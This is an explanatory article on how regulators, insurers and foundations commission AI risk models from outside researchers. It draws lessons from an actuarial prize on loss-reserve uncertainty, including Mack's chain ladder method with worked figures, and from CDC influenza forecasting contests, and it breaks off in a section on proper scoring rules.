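# Grants, Prizes and Calls for Papers as Ways to Commission AI Risk Models from Outside Researchers

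## What an AI risk model is and how outsiders are paid to build one

An AI risk model is an explicit, reproducible account of how an artificial intelligence system could cause harm, with estimates of how likely the harm is and how large it would be. A regulator can use one to decide which systems need restrictions, and an insurer can use one to set a premium. Few such bodies have the staff to build a risk model alone, so they and the foundations that fund AI safety research pay outside researchers through calls for papers, grants, prizes or contracts. The body that asks or pays for the model is its commissioner.

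Risk models were used for nuclear reactors before they were applied to AI. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the component failures and human errors that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through the success or failure of each safety system. Analysts assign a probability to every branch and combine the probabilities. This approach depends on engineers being able to list the ways a reactor can fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems don't meet that condition, because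 people use them for open-ended tasks in settings that nobody listed beforehand.

### What counts as a risk model

Jackson and colleagues divide the work into two parts. Scenario building lays out chains of events, called risk scenarios, that lead from a cause to a harm. Risk estimation then assigns probabilities and sizes to the steps of each chain. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place this analysis in the middle of a longer process that other industries already follow, in which an organisation identifies what could go wrong, analyses likelihood and consequences, and then uses that analysis to help decide whether the risk is acceptable.

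An invented example shows the parts. Suppose that criminals attack a certain kind of firm 200 times a year, that 2% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs $5 million on average. The expected loss is

200 × 0.02 × $5 million = $20 million a year.

Now suppose that an AI system lets the criminals attack more often and more skilfully, so that attacks rise to 300 and the success rate to 3%. The expected loss becomes

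300 × 0.03 × $5 million = $45 million a year,

and the risk model attributes the difference, $25 million a year, to AI. Had only the number of attacks risen, or only the success rate, the loss would have grown by $10 million. The remaining $5 million arises because the additional attacks are also the more successful ones.

Multiplying the averages assumes that the parameters are independent. Suppose the modeller considers two cases equally likely: AI gives no help at all (200 attacks, 2% success) or a great deal of help (400 attacks, 4% success). The averages are still 300 attacks and 3%, but the expected loss is now $50 million, the midpoint of $20 million and $80 million. This is $5 million more than multiplying the averages gives, because the two quantities rise together. Jackson and colleagues expect such links in practice, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software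 is probably also good at helping it escape detection, but they report that most current risk models treat the parameters as independent. To account for links between every pair of parameters, a modeller would have to estimate ten links for five parameters and 45 for ten.

A capability test supplies only a small part of such a calculation. If the AI system in the example solved 40% of a set of hacking exercises, someone would still have to estimate how that score moves the success rate from 2% to 3%, and the score would not help them estimate how many criminals would use the system or what a break-in costs. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat capabilities as sources of risk and benchmark scores as evidence that a capability exists. A list of hazards supplies even less of the calculation. Modellers can check the MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues many potential and observed risks,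 often overlapping, to see whether they have missed an important scenario, but a catalogue does not give the frequency of any entry. An essay may describe the same attack in persuasive detail, but readers can use it to compare two safeguards or set a limit only if its author commits to numbers and shows how they were reached. Jackson and colleagues find that most writing on catastrophic AI risk has this problem.

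### Who asks for risk models

The most direct legal demand comes from Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI systems to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through the market or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out steps for meeting this duty. A company that signs the Code agrees to write scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk by "at least state-of-the-art" methods, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and report the results to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The company may proceed with a system only if it finds the risks acceptable. Every signatory must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

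The Code does not specify a modelling method. Its glossary defines the state of the art only broadly, as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. It also limits "systemic risk modelling" to the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Probability and severity belong to a separate estimation step, for which the Code accepts a verbal score such as "moderate". A full risk model requires both steps, but a company could arguably complete both without producing any figure comparable to the $25 million above.

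This gap gives outsiders an opening. In their memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), Eder, Oueslati and colleagues observe that neither the Act nor the Code settles which measures qualify as state of the art or how to judge between competing claims. They propose that a method should qualify if companies can feasibly adopt it, its burden is proportionate to its effect, and independent experts can scrutinise it. The Future Society, a think tank that helped to write the memo, adds in a summary of the same title (2026) that anyone could advance the state of the art with a claim that had passed peer review, independent reproduction or a similar test. If the AI Office took this view, a method funded by a foundation could become the standard that companies have to meet. The memo is still a proposal, and some of the people who wrote it work for organisations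 that develop risk models.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The underlying obligations have applied since 2 August 2025.

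California's Senate Bill 53, whose text the document archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates a weaker demand. The law covers developers that train AI systems with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a system, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition doesn't specify a probability, and the thresholds that developers must describe are for capabilities, so a developer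 could probably comply with capability tests and a written judgement.

To serve the Californian definition, a risk model would have to estimate how likely losses of different sizes are, and above all the chance of one very large loss. The output in the invented example is instead an expected loss of $45 million a year, which consists of nine successful attacks at $5 million each, all far below $1 billion.

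New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has passed no comprehensive statute to replace them, and on 2 December 2026 Keith (2026) still described the states as acting without one in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, could change this. Its July version would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November one of the bill's two sponsors outlined a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective, but had not released the full text by the end of that month.

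Insurers have their own reason to want risk models. A premium has to cover expected claims, the insurer's costs and a margin for bad years. For established risks, insurers can estimate claims from past losses, but AI has changed too quickly for past losses to be a safe guide. An insurer covering the firms in the invented example would need to know whether to plan for $20 million or $45 million, and how much worse a bad year could be.

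### Why commissioners go outside, and what they give up

A company that assesses its own product has a commercial reason to find the risk small. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper held that no organisation should both sell services to an AI developer and later audit it, and some wanted developers to produce baseline risk models for outsiders to test and challenge. The workshop included 22 experts, and several of the paper's authors build risk models themselves, so its conclusions are informed opinion from interested parties. But the Code similarly counts an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A research group funded mainly by developers' fees would struggle to meet that standard, whereas money from a regulator or a foundation avoids the problem.

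A more practical reason is the skills required. A useful estimate of how far AI helps an attacker requires knowledge of both the attack, such as a computer intrusion or the making of a pathogen, and how AI systems behave. Workshop participants considered people with both kinds of knowledge very rare. A regulator is unlikely to employ several of them, and it may need them for only a few months.

Commissioners may also want more than one model. The research group SaferAI has published a six-step method that estimates the loss from selected scenarios, while Jackson and different co-authors have proposed Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. Researchers have not agreed on which structure suits which risk. Jackson and colleagues recommend running several risk models side by side, as climate scientists and epidemiologists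 do, and treating disagreement as a sign of which assumptions matter most. Outside teams can work in parallel, which a single internal office seldom does. Agreement between them calls for some caution, because teams that consult the same few experts may agree for that reason alone.

The first drawback of commissioning a model from outsiders is that they have less access to data. The best evidence on how criminals use an AI system is in the developer's usage logs and incident records. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the incident reports and internal-use assessments it sends to the state are exempt from California's public records law. Signatories to the European Code, by contrast, undertake to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released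 systems, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a system qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. An outsider with such access can measure what the system is able to do, but not how many people are trying to misuse it, which accounts for the difference between 200 and 300 attacks in the invented example.

Commissioning a model from outsiders also means giving up control over timing. Under California's default schedule, summaries of internal risk are due every three months. Research moves more slowly. Eder and colleagues discussed an early version of their memo at a workshop on 22 October 2025 and published it on 29 April 2026, even though it was a policy memo that required no calculations. An outside team may also have moved on to other work by the time a new AI system makes the team's estimates obsolete.

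### Four ways of paying

Grants, prizes and calls for papers differ in what the commissioner buys, when it pays, and who loses money if no usable risk model results.

| Means | What the commissioner pays for | When | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for papers | Review and publication of finished work, sometimes with a prize | After submission | Authors |
| Grant | Research effort by a chosen team | Before or during the work | Commissioner |
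| Prize | The entries judged or measured best | After the work | Entrants |
| Contract | Deliverables that the commissioner has specified | On delivery or in stages | Contractor for missed deliverables, commissioner for a wrong specification |

A regulator that wants an estimate like the $25 million can issue a call for papers, which states the question publicly and invites finished work. Universities or other employers pay the researchers' salaries, so the call is cheap, but the regulator receives only what people with time to spare choose to write. A prize adds money for the best entries and may attract people who would not write for publication alone. However, it pays the losers nothing, and the regulator needs a defensible way to rank the entries.

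With a grant, the regulator pays a team before anyone knows whether the method will work, and leaves the team largely free to change course. This suits a question that nobody yet knows how to answer, but the regulator can't recover the money if the team produces an interesting paper and no working estimate. With a contract, the regulator specifies what it wants, such as a working calculation with documentation and a year of updates, and can refuse to pay for anything less. It often owns the result too. But the regulator has to understand the problem well enough to know what to ask for, and a contractor can meet the specification exactly and still deliver a risk model built for the wrong question.

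Commissioners usually find grantees and contractors through a request for proposals, in which they publicly invite people to submit plans and choose which to fund. They also combine methods, for instance by attaching a prize to a call for papers. The choice of method affects what participants produce and who takes part. For example, a researcher without a salary can seldom afford to enter a contest that pays only the winner.

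### When a risk model is usable

Commissioners pay for a document, a piece of software or both, but what they get may not be useful to them. A model is usable if someone other than its author can run it, check it, update it and apply it to a decision.

To run the model, another analyst needs the inputs, the calculation and enough instruction to reproduce the $45 million total and recalculate it with different numbers. To check the model, the analyst also needs to trace each number to its source and see how much the result changes when that number changes. If the 3% success rate came from a panel of six experts, a reviewer would want to know what question the experts answered and how widely their answers varied. Validating a risk model, which means comparing it with evidence its builders did not use, is harder because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

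How easily a model can be updated depends partly on its design. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumption behind every parameter, along with its evidence and the modeller's confidence in it, so that maintainers can see which assumptions a new event has overturned. Participants in their workshop generally wanted revisions to follow such events, for example the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only a fixed schedule. Someone also needs the money and the mandate to make the revisions, and a grant or prize that ends with publication provides neither.

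A risk model has been used in a decision if the record shows that an identifiable body drew on it in setting a premium, fixing a threshold, choosing a safeguard or delaying a release. A citation in a policy paper is weaker evidence of use. This test is separate from the other three because decision-makers may ignore a sound model or rely on a poor one. The decision also determines how good the model has to be. Two risk models might put the loss in the invented example at $45 million and $90 million but rank two safeguards in the same order by how much of the loss each would prevent. That would be enough for a firm choosing between the safeguards, but an insurer setting a premium would need to know which estimate was closer to the truth.

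## The actuaries' prize for measuring the uncertainty of loss reserves

An insurer can take many years to finish paying for one year's accidents, because some claims arrive late and others spend years in court. Meanwhile, it holds a loss reserve, an estimate of what it still owes on accidents that have already happened. If the estimate is too low, the company may be insolvent without knowing it. In 1992 a committee of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance, opened a prize competition on measuring how wrong a reserve might be.

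Actuaries already had many ways to calculate a reserve, but Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, could name only a few published papers that also estimated its likely error. An actuary who wanted to add a safety margin often had to rely on judgement. Under Canada's professional standard, actuaries chose a margin for the growth of claims from a range of 0 to 15%, according to a paper by Stephen Philbrick that the Casualty Actuarial Society (1994) published alongside the competition entries. Philbrick linked the growing interest in margins to recent insolvencies among insurers. He also found that actuaries had not agreed on what a margin was. It could be the extra sum another company would want to take over the claims, the sum that keeps the chance of insolvency acceptably low, or the sum that makes the reserve sufficient in,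 say, 75% or 90% of cases. To calculate either of the last two, an actuary needs a probability distribution for the unpaid claims.

### The call and the entries

Hayne and Murphy (1993) report in *Calculation of Probability Levels for Loss Reserves* that the competition, on "Calculating Probability Levels for Loss Reserves", drew eighteen papers. The winners shared up to $10,000, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Theory of Risk Prize* page. A review committee judged entries on their practical focus, theoretical soundness, recognition of different sources of uncertainty, and inclusion of an example that readers could replicate. Entrants did not have to belong to the society, and the committee could withhold the prize if no paper was good enough.

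Richard Verrall won first prize in 1993. Thomas Mack, who worked for the reinsurer Munich Re, tied with Ben Zehnwirth for second. Even if the society paid the full $10,000, it spent less than $560 per entry. Fifteen of the eighteen papers won no money.

None of the judging criteria concerned accuracy. Entrants could have applied their methods to old data and compared the results with what insurers later paid, but the criteria did not require it. The judges therefore ranked arguments and examples without a measure of which method forecast best.

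The society published ten of the papers in the spring of 1994 in its *Forum*, a journal without peer review. The committee edited the selection. *Introduction*, by committee member Gary Venter, attributes the absence of the other papers to "various constraints", but also says that several of them analysed reserving well without addressing the committee's question of how to measure variability, and that others had promising ideas that were not fully worked out into calculations. An insurer could not have used either kind of paper to attach a probability to its reserve.

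Some of the published papers would also have needed further work from anyone who wanted to use them. Daniel Lyons simulated how individual claims grow over time, but he chose the inputs by judgement and did not explain how to derive them from real claims. Louis Doray found that the most popular reserving method gives too low a figure if his own regression model is correct, but Venter observed that Doray had not verified the model. Venter also suspected that a formula in Changseob Joe Kim's paper gave the variance for the wrong forecast year.

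Roger Hayne and Robert Brown warned about the size of the problem in entries that won no prize. Hayne, who was the committee's vice-chairman by the time of publication, applied several reserving methods to the same data and included the differences between their results in his estimate of uncertainty, which rose significantly. Brown studied a large sample of insurers and found that their reserves had been too high or too low together, in cycles, and that some companies had stayed better reserved than others for long periods. A method that treats each company's errors as random and independent would miss both patterns.

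Verrall and Zehnwirth fitted regression models to the logarithms of claim payments. Venter praised the breadth of Verrall's paper but noted that actuaries disagreed about one of its statistical corrections. He criticised Zehnwirth for presenting some assumptions as facts, for example that the logarithms of early payments follow a normal distribution. Mack instead started with the method that most actuaries already used and worked out the assumptions under which it would be correct.

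### The chain ladder method

That method is the chain ladder. Actuaries arrange past claims in a triangle, with a row for each year in which accidents happened and a column for each year since. Recent accident years have shorter rows because less time has passed. In the invented example below, upright figures are an insurer's total payments so far, in millions of dollars, and italic figures are projections.

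| Accident year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 120 | 150 | 165 |
| 2 | 100 | 180 | 210 | *231* |
| 3 | 120 | 180 | *216* | *237.6* |
| 4 | 125 | *200* | *240* | *264* |

The actuary first estimates how much payments usually grow from one column to the next. Payments for accident years 1 to 3 totaled 80 + 100 + 120 = 300 after one year and 120 + 180 + 180 = 480 after two, so the first development factor is 480 / 300 = 1.6. The same calculation for accident years 1 and 2 gives a second factor of 360 / 300 = 1.2. Only accident year 1 has reached the last column, so the third factor is 165 / 150 = 1.1.

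The actuary then multiplies the latest figure in each row by the factors it still has to pass through. For accident year 4 the projected final cost is

125 × 1.6 × 1.2 × 1.1 = $264 million.

The insurer has already paid $125 million of this, so it needs a reserve of $139 million. Accident years 2 and 3 need reserves of $21 million and $57.6 million. The total reserve is $217.6 million, assuming payments stop after the fourth year.

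### Mack's three assumptions

Many actuaries liked the chain ladder method because it seemed to require almost no assumptions. Mack's prize paper, *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1994), showed that the method's formulas imply three assumptions, and that an actuary who accepts all three can calculate the likely error of the reserve.

One assumption of the chain ladder is that the expected total next year equals this year's total multiplied by a factor that is the same for every accident year, even one whose payments have just risen unusually fast. Mack warned against using the method in a business where fast growth tends to precede slow growth. In the example, payments for accident year 2 rose by a factor of 1.8 and then by only 1.17, while those for accident year 1 rose by 1.5 and then 1.25. Two rows are too few to establish a pattern, but similar differences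 across a larger triangle would be a reason to doubt the reserve.

The chain ladder also assumes that accident years are independent of one another. Inflation or a change in how the insurer handles claims can break this assumption, because either would affect payments on several accident years at once.

The remaining assumption is that the variance of next year's total is proportional to this year's total. Mack wrote the constant of proportionality for step k as σₖ². The factor of 1.6 is an average of the growth in three accident years, with more weight on years with larger payments. In statistical theory, these weights are appropriate only if growth is steadier in the larger years, as the assumption implies.

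His paper included plots and two statistical tests that an actuary could use to check the assumptions against a given triangle. If the assumptions failed, he advised against using the chain ladder at all. About two-fifths of the paper was a worked example, which suited a competition that rewarded replication.

### From the variance to the standard error

The first step in the calculation is to measure how far individual accident years strayed from the average factor. In the example, payments in accident years 1 to 3 grew by 1.5, 1.8 and 1.5 over the first step, against an average of 1.6. Mack's formula weights each squared difference by the starting payments and divides the sum by the number of accident years minus one:

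σ₁² = [80 × (1.5 − 1.6)² + 100 × (1.8 − 1.6)² + 120 × (1.5 − 1.6)²] / 2 = 3.0.

The same formula gives σ₂² = 0.5. It can't give σ₃², because the one remaining row has only one observation, which was already used to estimate the factor. Mack's simplest remedy is to assume that the variance keeps falling at the same rate, which makes σ₃² equal to 0.5 × 0.5 / 3.0, or about 0.083.

The standard error is an estimate of the typical distance between the reserve and what the insurer will really have to pay. For a single accident year, its square is

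(projected final cost)² × the sum, over the remaining steps k, of (σₖ² / fₖ²) × (1/Cₖ + 1/Sₖ).

Here fₖ is the development factor, Cₖ is the accident year's own total at the start of the step, and Sₖ is the sum of the past totals from which the actuary estimated the factor. The term 1/Cₖ reflects chance variation in future payments, which remains even if the factor is exactly right. The term 1/Sₖ reflects the possibility that the factor itself is wrong because it rests on few observations. Accident year 2 has only one step left, so its squared standard error is

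231² × (0.083 / 1.1²) × (1/210 + 1/150) = 42,

and its standard error is the square root, about $6.5 million.

| Accident year | Reserve ($ million) | Standard error ($ million) | Standard error as a share of reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.0 | 6.5 | 31% |
| 3 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 26% |
| 4 | 139.0 | 34.3 | 25% |
| All | 217.6 | 41.8 | 19% |

Accident year 4 accounts for most of the uncertainty. Nearly four-fifths of its squared standard error comes from the first step, where past growth ranged from 1.5 to 1.8. About a third comes from error in the estimated factors, which more data would reduce.

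The errors in the three accident years' reserves are related because the actuary uses the same factor of 1.1 for all three years. If that factor is too low, all three reserves are too low. To account for this, Mack's formula for the overall error adds 309 to the sum of the three years' squared standard errors, which is 1,439. This raises the overall standard error from $37.9 million to $41.8 million.

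An insurer that wants a reserve sufficient in 90% of cases must also choose the shape of the distribution. Mack suggested a normal distribution when there are many outstanding claims, and a lognormal one, which has a longer upper tail, when the distribution is skewed. In the example, the choice makes little difference at the 90% level, where the reserve is $271 million under the normal distribution and $273 million under the lognormal. It matters more at the 99.5% level, where the reserves are $325 million and $349 million. The standard error was estimated from the triangle, but the triangle contains far too few observations to show which distribution fits better at that level.

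### What the formula leaves out

Mack applied his formula to two published sets of claims in his 1993 article. The standard error was 13% of the total reserve for the more regular set and 26% for an irregular set of mortgage guarantee claims, so the formula reflected the difference in reliability. For the mortgage claims, the chain ladder gave a reserve of about 14.5 million, while a regression method that other actuaries used gave 22 million, about two chain ladder standard errors higher. An insurer that knew only the standard error of its chosen method would have had a poor idea of how much the reserve depended on the choice of method.

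Mack acknowledged that his standard error covers chance variation and estimation error, but not the possibility that the model is wrong or that the future will differ from the past. His extreme example was asbestos, which led to a kind of claim that insurers had no reason to expect from earlier data. Past losses are an unsafe guide to AI risk for the same reason.

Venter ended his introduction with six open questions, including which method suits which kind of data and how to measure uncertainty for a company with little data or data that had recently changed. More work was needed on correlations, both within a triangle and between lines of insurance, and on the "tail", the payments made after the triangle's last column. In the example, any payment after the fourth year would be added to the $217.6 million. Regression models also could not represent a year with no payments, which small companies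 can expect to see.

The remaining question was how to validate the models. An actuary can reject a model that fits the triangle badly, but Venter warned that a good fit is little assurance of accurate forecasts. He thought users might always have to understand a model's assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable.

### Later use and tests against real outcomes

Mack answered one of the questions himself in *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1999), which gave a simpler, step-by-step way to compute the formula and showed how to include a tail factor. By then the prize paper had reached actuaries outside the society, as the British profession had reprinted it in its *Claims Reserving Manual* in September 1997. In that version, Mack (1997) included a more thorough test for effects that hit several accident years at once.

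The method also became part of actuaries' training. *Study Guide on Measuring the Variability of Chain-Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Stolyarov, 2011) prepared candidates for a Casualty Actuarial Society exam and, in a version updated in 2015, for a Society of Actuaries exam. EconPapers lists 113 citations of Mack's 1993 article. This is good evidence that others could learn, check and run Mack's method. It is only indirect evidence that insurers used the method in decisions, since a syllabus does not show which insurers changed a reserve because of it.

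Testing the forecasts took longer, because it requires many insurers' triangles from a past date and a record of what those insurers paid afterwards. Glenn Meyers, who had sat on the prize committee in 1994, and Peng Shi built such a database from the annual statements that American insurers file with their regulators, and the society put it on its website. *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models* (Meyers, 2015) describes the database, which holds hundreds of triangles with their outcomes. *The Retrospective Testing of Stochastic Loss Reserve Models* (Meyers and Shi, 2011) gave the first results, seventeen years after the society had published the prize papers, and covered two models other than those in the prize papers.

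Meyers later included Mack's. The test Meyers (2012) presented to actuaries in Mexico uses 50 insurers in each of four lines of business: commercial car insurance, personal car insurance, workers' compensation and other liability. For each insurer, the model produces a probability distribution for total claims ten years after each accident year began. The tester then finds where the true total falls in that distribution. If the insurer in the example ended up paying $271 million on its outstanding claims, that amount would fall at the 90th percentile of the normal distribution calculated above.

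One such result is uninformative, since even with a correct model, one outcome in ten will land above the 90th percentile. Across 200 insurers, however, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100, with about 20 outcomes in each tenth of the range. If the top and bottom tenths each contain many more than 20, the model has understated the uncertainty. If the outcomes cluster only near the top, its reserves are too low.

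The second edition of the resulting monograph, *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models* (Meyers, 2021), first tests Mack's model on incurred claims, which are payments plus the insurer's estimates for claims still open. Meyers then proposes Bayesian models that perform better. One feature he examines is correlation between accident years, which Mack's independence assumption rules out. Mack's method can still be useful, but the better results from other models show that two decades of teaching and citation had not established how well it forecast.

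Even this test is weak for the extreme outcomes that matter most to regulators. Meyers (2013), in a talk with the same title as the monograph, noted that proposals for insurers' capital requirements, such as the European Union's Solvency II, relied on the 99.5th percentile of a model's distribution. If the model were correct, on average one outcome among 200 insurers would exceed that level. If the model made such outcomes look half as likely as they were, the average would be two, and the tester could easily get either result by chance. The outcomes are probably not independent either, as Brown's industry-wide cycles suggest. Estimates of rare AI catastrophes are even harder to test, since nobody has 200 comparable outcomes.

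### How actuaries commission research now

The Theory of Risk Prize did not become a regular source of models. The Casualty Actuarial Society held no competition from 1994 to 2009 and discontinued the prize in 2010, so no later round under that name took up Venter's questions. Researchers continued to work on them through ordinary publication, which the society rewarded separately. Its *Variance Prize*, currently $5,000, goes to the best papers in its peer-reviewed journal, and in 2014 it went to three authors who had tested another popular reserving method against real outcomes. This kind of prize can recognise validation after it has been done, but the society does not choose the subject.

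Setting a subject may also leave entrants too little time to research it. The British profession usually named a topic, but it did not do so when it announced the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Brian Hey Prize 2002*, because it thought that earlier entrants might have had this problem. The eighteen entries of 1992 may have come in partly because Mack, Verrall, Zehnwirth and others had already been working on reserve uncertainty for years. Mack's 1993 article cites earlier work by all three. A commissioner with a newer question could not count on so much research already being under way.

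The society in effect paid one author directly for a question it could specify and used a prize for one it could not. Its Committee on Reserves funded Philbrick's paper and asked him how company accounts should treat a margin for uncertainty. The committee told him not to concentrate on how to calculate the margin, and he assumed that others would develop a satisfactory method. The competition entries in the same issue attempted part of that task.

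Actuarial bodies still use both approaches and have extended them to new subjects, including AI risk, on which they issued a call for essays. In 2026 they issued a call for papers on reinsurance and a request for proposals on climate risk, with awards typically of $40,000 to $50,000 and at most $75,000. Prices have slightly more than doubled since 1992, so after inflation a typical award is worth roughly twice the entire earlier prize fund of $10,000. It could pay for some months of a researcher's time, which a share of the earlier fund could not.

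The actuaries' international section for financial and enterprise risk, AFIR-ERM, offered both prizes and grants in a 2019 call and expected authors to supply their code. Mack's readers didn't need code, because they could rebuild his formula in a spreadsheet and check it against his example. Lyons's simulation would have been much harder to reproduce from a written description, as are many risk models that run thousands of simulated cases.

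## Influenza forecasting contests and how predictions are scored

The actuaries who judged the 1992 competition had no measure of which method forecast best. A commissioner of flu forecasts can find out within months which was most accurate, because American clinics report weekly how many of their patients have flu-like symptoms. In November 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) offered $75,000 to the team that most closely predicted that winter's flu season.

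### The challenge of 2013–14

In a Federal Register notice (2013), CDC said that no published model had yet predicted the main features of a season accurately enough. The agency wanted such predictions to plan vaccination campaigns and direct resources. It chose a prize because it expected to spend less than through its usual funding and to receive forecasts made by several methods, rather than the single method a grant to one team would have bought. Entrants could use any model that drew on digital data, such as Twitter posts or internet searches. They kept their intellectual property but gave CDC a non-exclusive licence to use their solutions.

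Teams had to forecast when the season would start, when it would peak, how high the peak would be and how long the season would last. All four were defined by the share of outpatient visits for flu-like illness in ILINet, a network of more than 2,900 healthcare providers. A season started when that share rose above 2.0% and stayed there for at least two more weeks. Each team had to submit nine forecasts, one roughly every two weeks. The notice appeared on 25 November and the first forecast was due on 2 December, which favoured teams that already had a model.

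Two CDC employees from outside the Influenza Division and one academic judged the challenge (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016). They awarded up to 100 points: 65 for accuracy, timeliness and reliability, 25 for methodology, and 10 for how much of the country the source data covered. Regional forecasts could earn up to 50 more. A forecast counted as accurate if it came within one week or one percentage point of the actual value. Judges considered a team's statement of its own uncertainty only under methodology, so a team that gave the peak week a 40% chance could earn the same points for accuracy as a team that was certain of it.

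Sixteen individuals or teams registered, and nine forecast everything that CDC required. Two of the nine submitted several sets of forecasts, bringing the total to thirteen sets. The season started in late November, peaked in the last week of December at 4.6% of visits, and lasted 14 weeks.

| Date of forecast | Start correct | Peak week correct | Peak height correct | Duration correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
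| 2 December | 3 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| 19 December | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 January | 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 16 January | 12 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 30 January | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| 27 March | 10 | 12 | 13 | 10 |

The median forecast of 2 December put the peak five weeks too late. On 2 January, when the surveillance data ended one week before the peak, only two of the thirteen forecasts were within a week of the correct date. Eleven were by 30 January, but by then the data included the peak. Three forecasts still had the start of the flu season wrong in late March, four months after it happened.

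The judges chose a team led by Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University. The team's algorithm used CDC's own data and Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from internet searches, according to *CDC's "Predict the Flu Season Challenge" Could Keep You Well in the Future* (2014) on the government website digital.gov. Biggerstaff and colleagues, who include Shaman and other contestants, did not conclude that his method was the best, because the teams had used different data as well as different models and one season was too short a test. They also thought forecasts needed more work before policymakers could rely on them.

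The prize worked better as a way to recruit modellers. Some of the nine teams had never forecast influenza before, and Biggerstaff and colleagues believed that contracts or grants would have produced far fewer forecasts. CDC paid for one member of every team, not only the winner, to travel to Atlanta and present the team's methods, and it offered participants authorship of the results paper.

### From a prize to a forecast hub

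CDC has run the contest every season since, under the name FluSight. In the second year, it added forecasts of flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead and began scoring probabilities with a logarithmic rule (Biggerstaff, 2018). *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* describes weekly forecasts for the nation and ten regions, which in 2018–19 ran from 29 October to 13 May. A team that forecast all four weeks ahead for all eleven areas over those 29 weeks would have made 1,276 short-term predictions, whereas the first contest tested each team on a single national peak.

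Organisers can manage forecasts on this scale only if every team submits them in the same format. In a forecast hub, teams send their files to a shared repository, and the organisers score them all against the same outcomes. The organisers also score a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast such as the average of past seasons. If a team can't beat the baseline, its forecast is no better than one CDC could easily have produced itself.

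The common format also lets organisers combine the forecasts. If one model predicts a peak of 3%, another predicts 5%, and the truth is 4.6%, the models miss by 1.6 and 0.4 points and their average misses by 0.6. The average is worse than the second model, but nobody knew beforehand which model would be more accurate. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports that an average of fourteen models from eleven teams beat predictions from historical trends. Forecasts of the season's start and peak week remained poor. Teams that had taken part before tended to do better.

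In 2017–18, four teams calling themselves the FluSight Network merged 21 models, giving more weight to those that had improved the combination's accuracy in past seasons. The combined model performed better on average than any of the 21, and it came second in a challenge with 22 teams. Averaging helps less when all the models err in the same direction, as they may if they use the same faulty data.

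FluSight now forecasts hospital admissions. In 2022–23, only 16 of the 26 participating teams submitted enough forecasts to qualify for the final evaluation. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) shows the combined forecast for the 2025–26 season state by state. Columbia was still contributing, as were California's health department and CDC's own forecasting centre, so two of the bodies that might act on the forecasts now also build models. Publication alone is still weak evidence that a hospital or health department has acted on a forecast.

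The funding method also changed. The forecasting platform Metaculus reports in *Metaculus Launches 2023/2024 FluSight Challenge* that CDC and an association of state epidemiologists invited funding proposals that season only from the previous year's winning teams, and funded only some of them. The contest had become a way to choose grantees based on their past performance. Metaculus itself offered $5,000 to the best forecasters on its platform.

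### Proper scoring rules

The commissioner needs a rule for scoring a forecast probability, such as 10%, against an event that either happens or doesn't. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

The Brier score, in the form where higher is better, is

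1 − (p − x)²,

where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Both are strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance. If she reports 10%, her expected Brier score is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.910,

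and her expected logarithmic score is

0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 = −0.325.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
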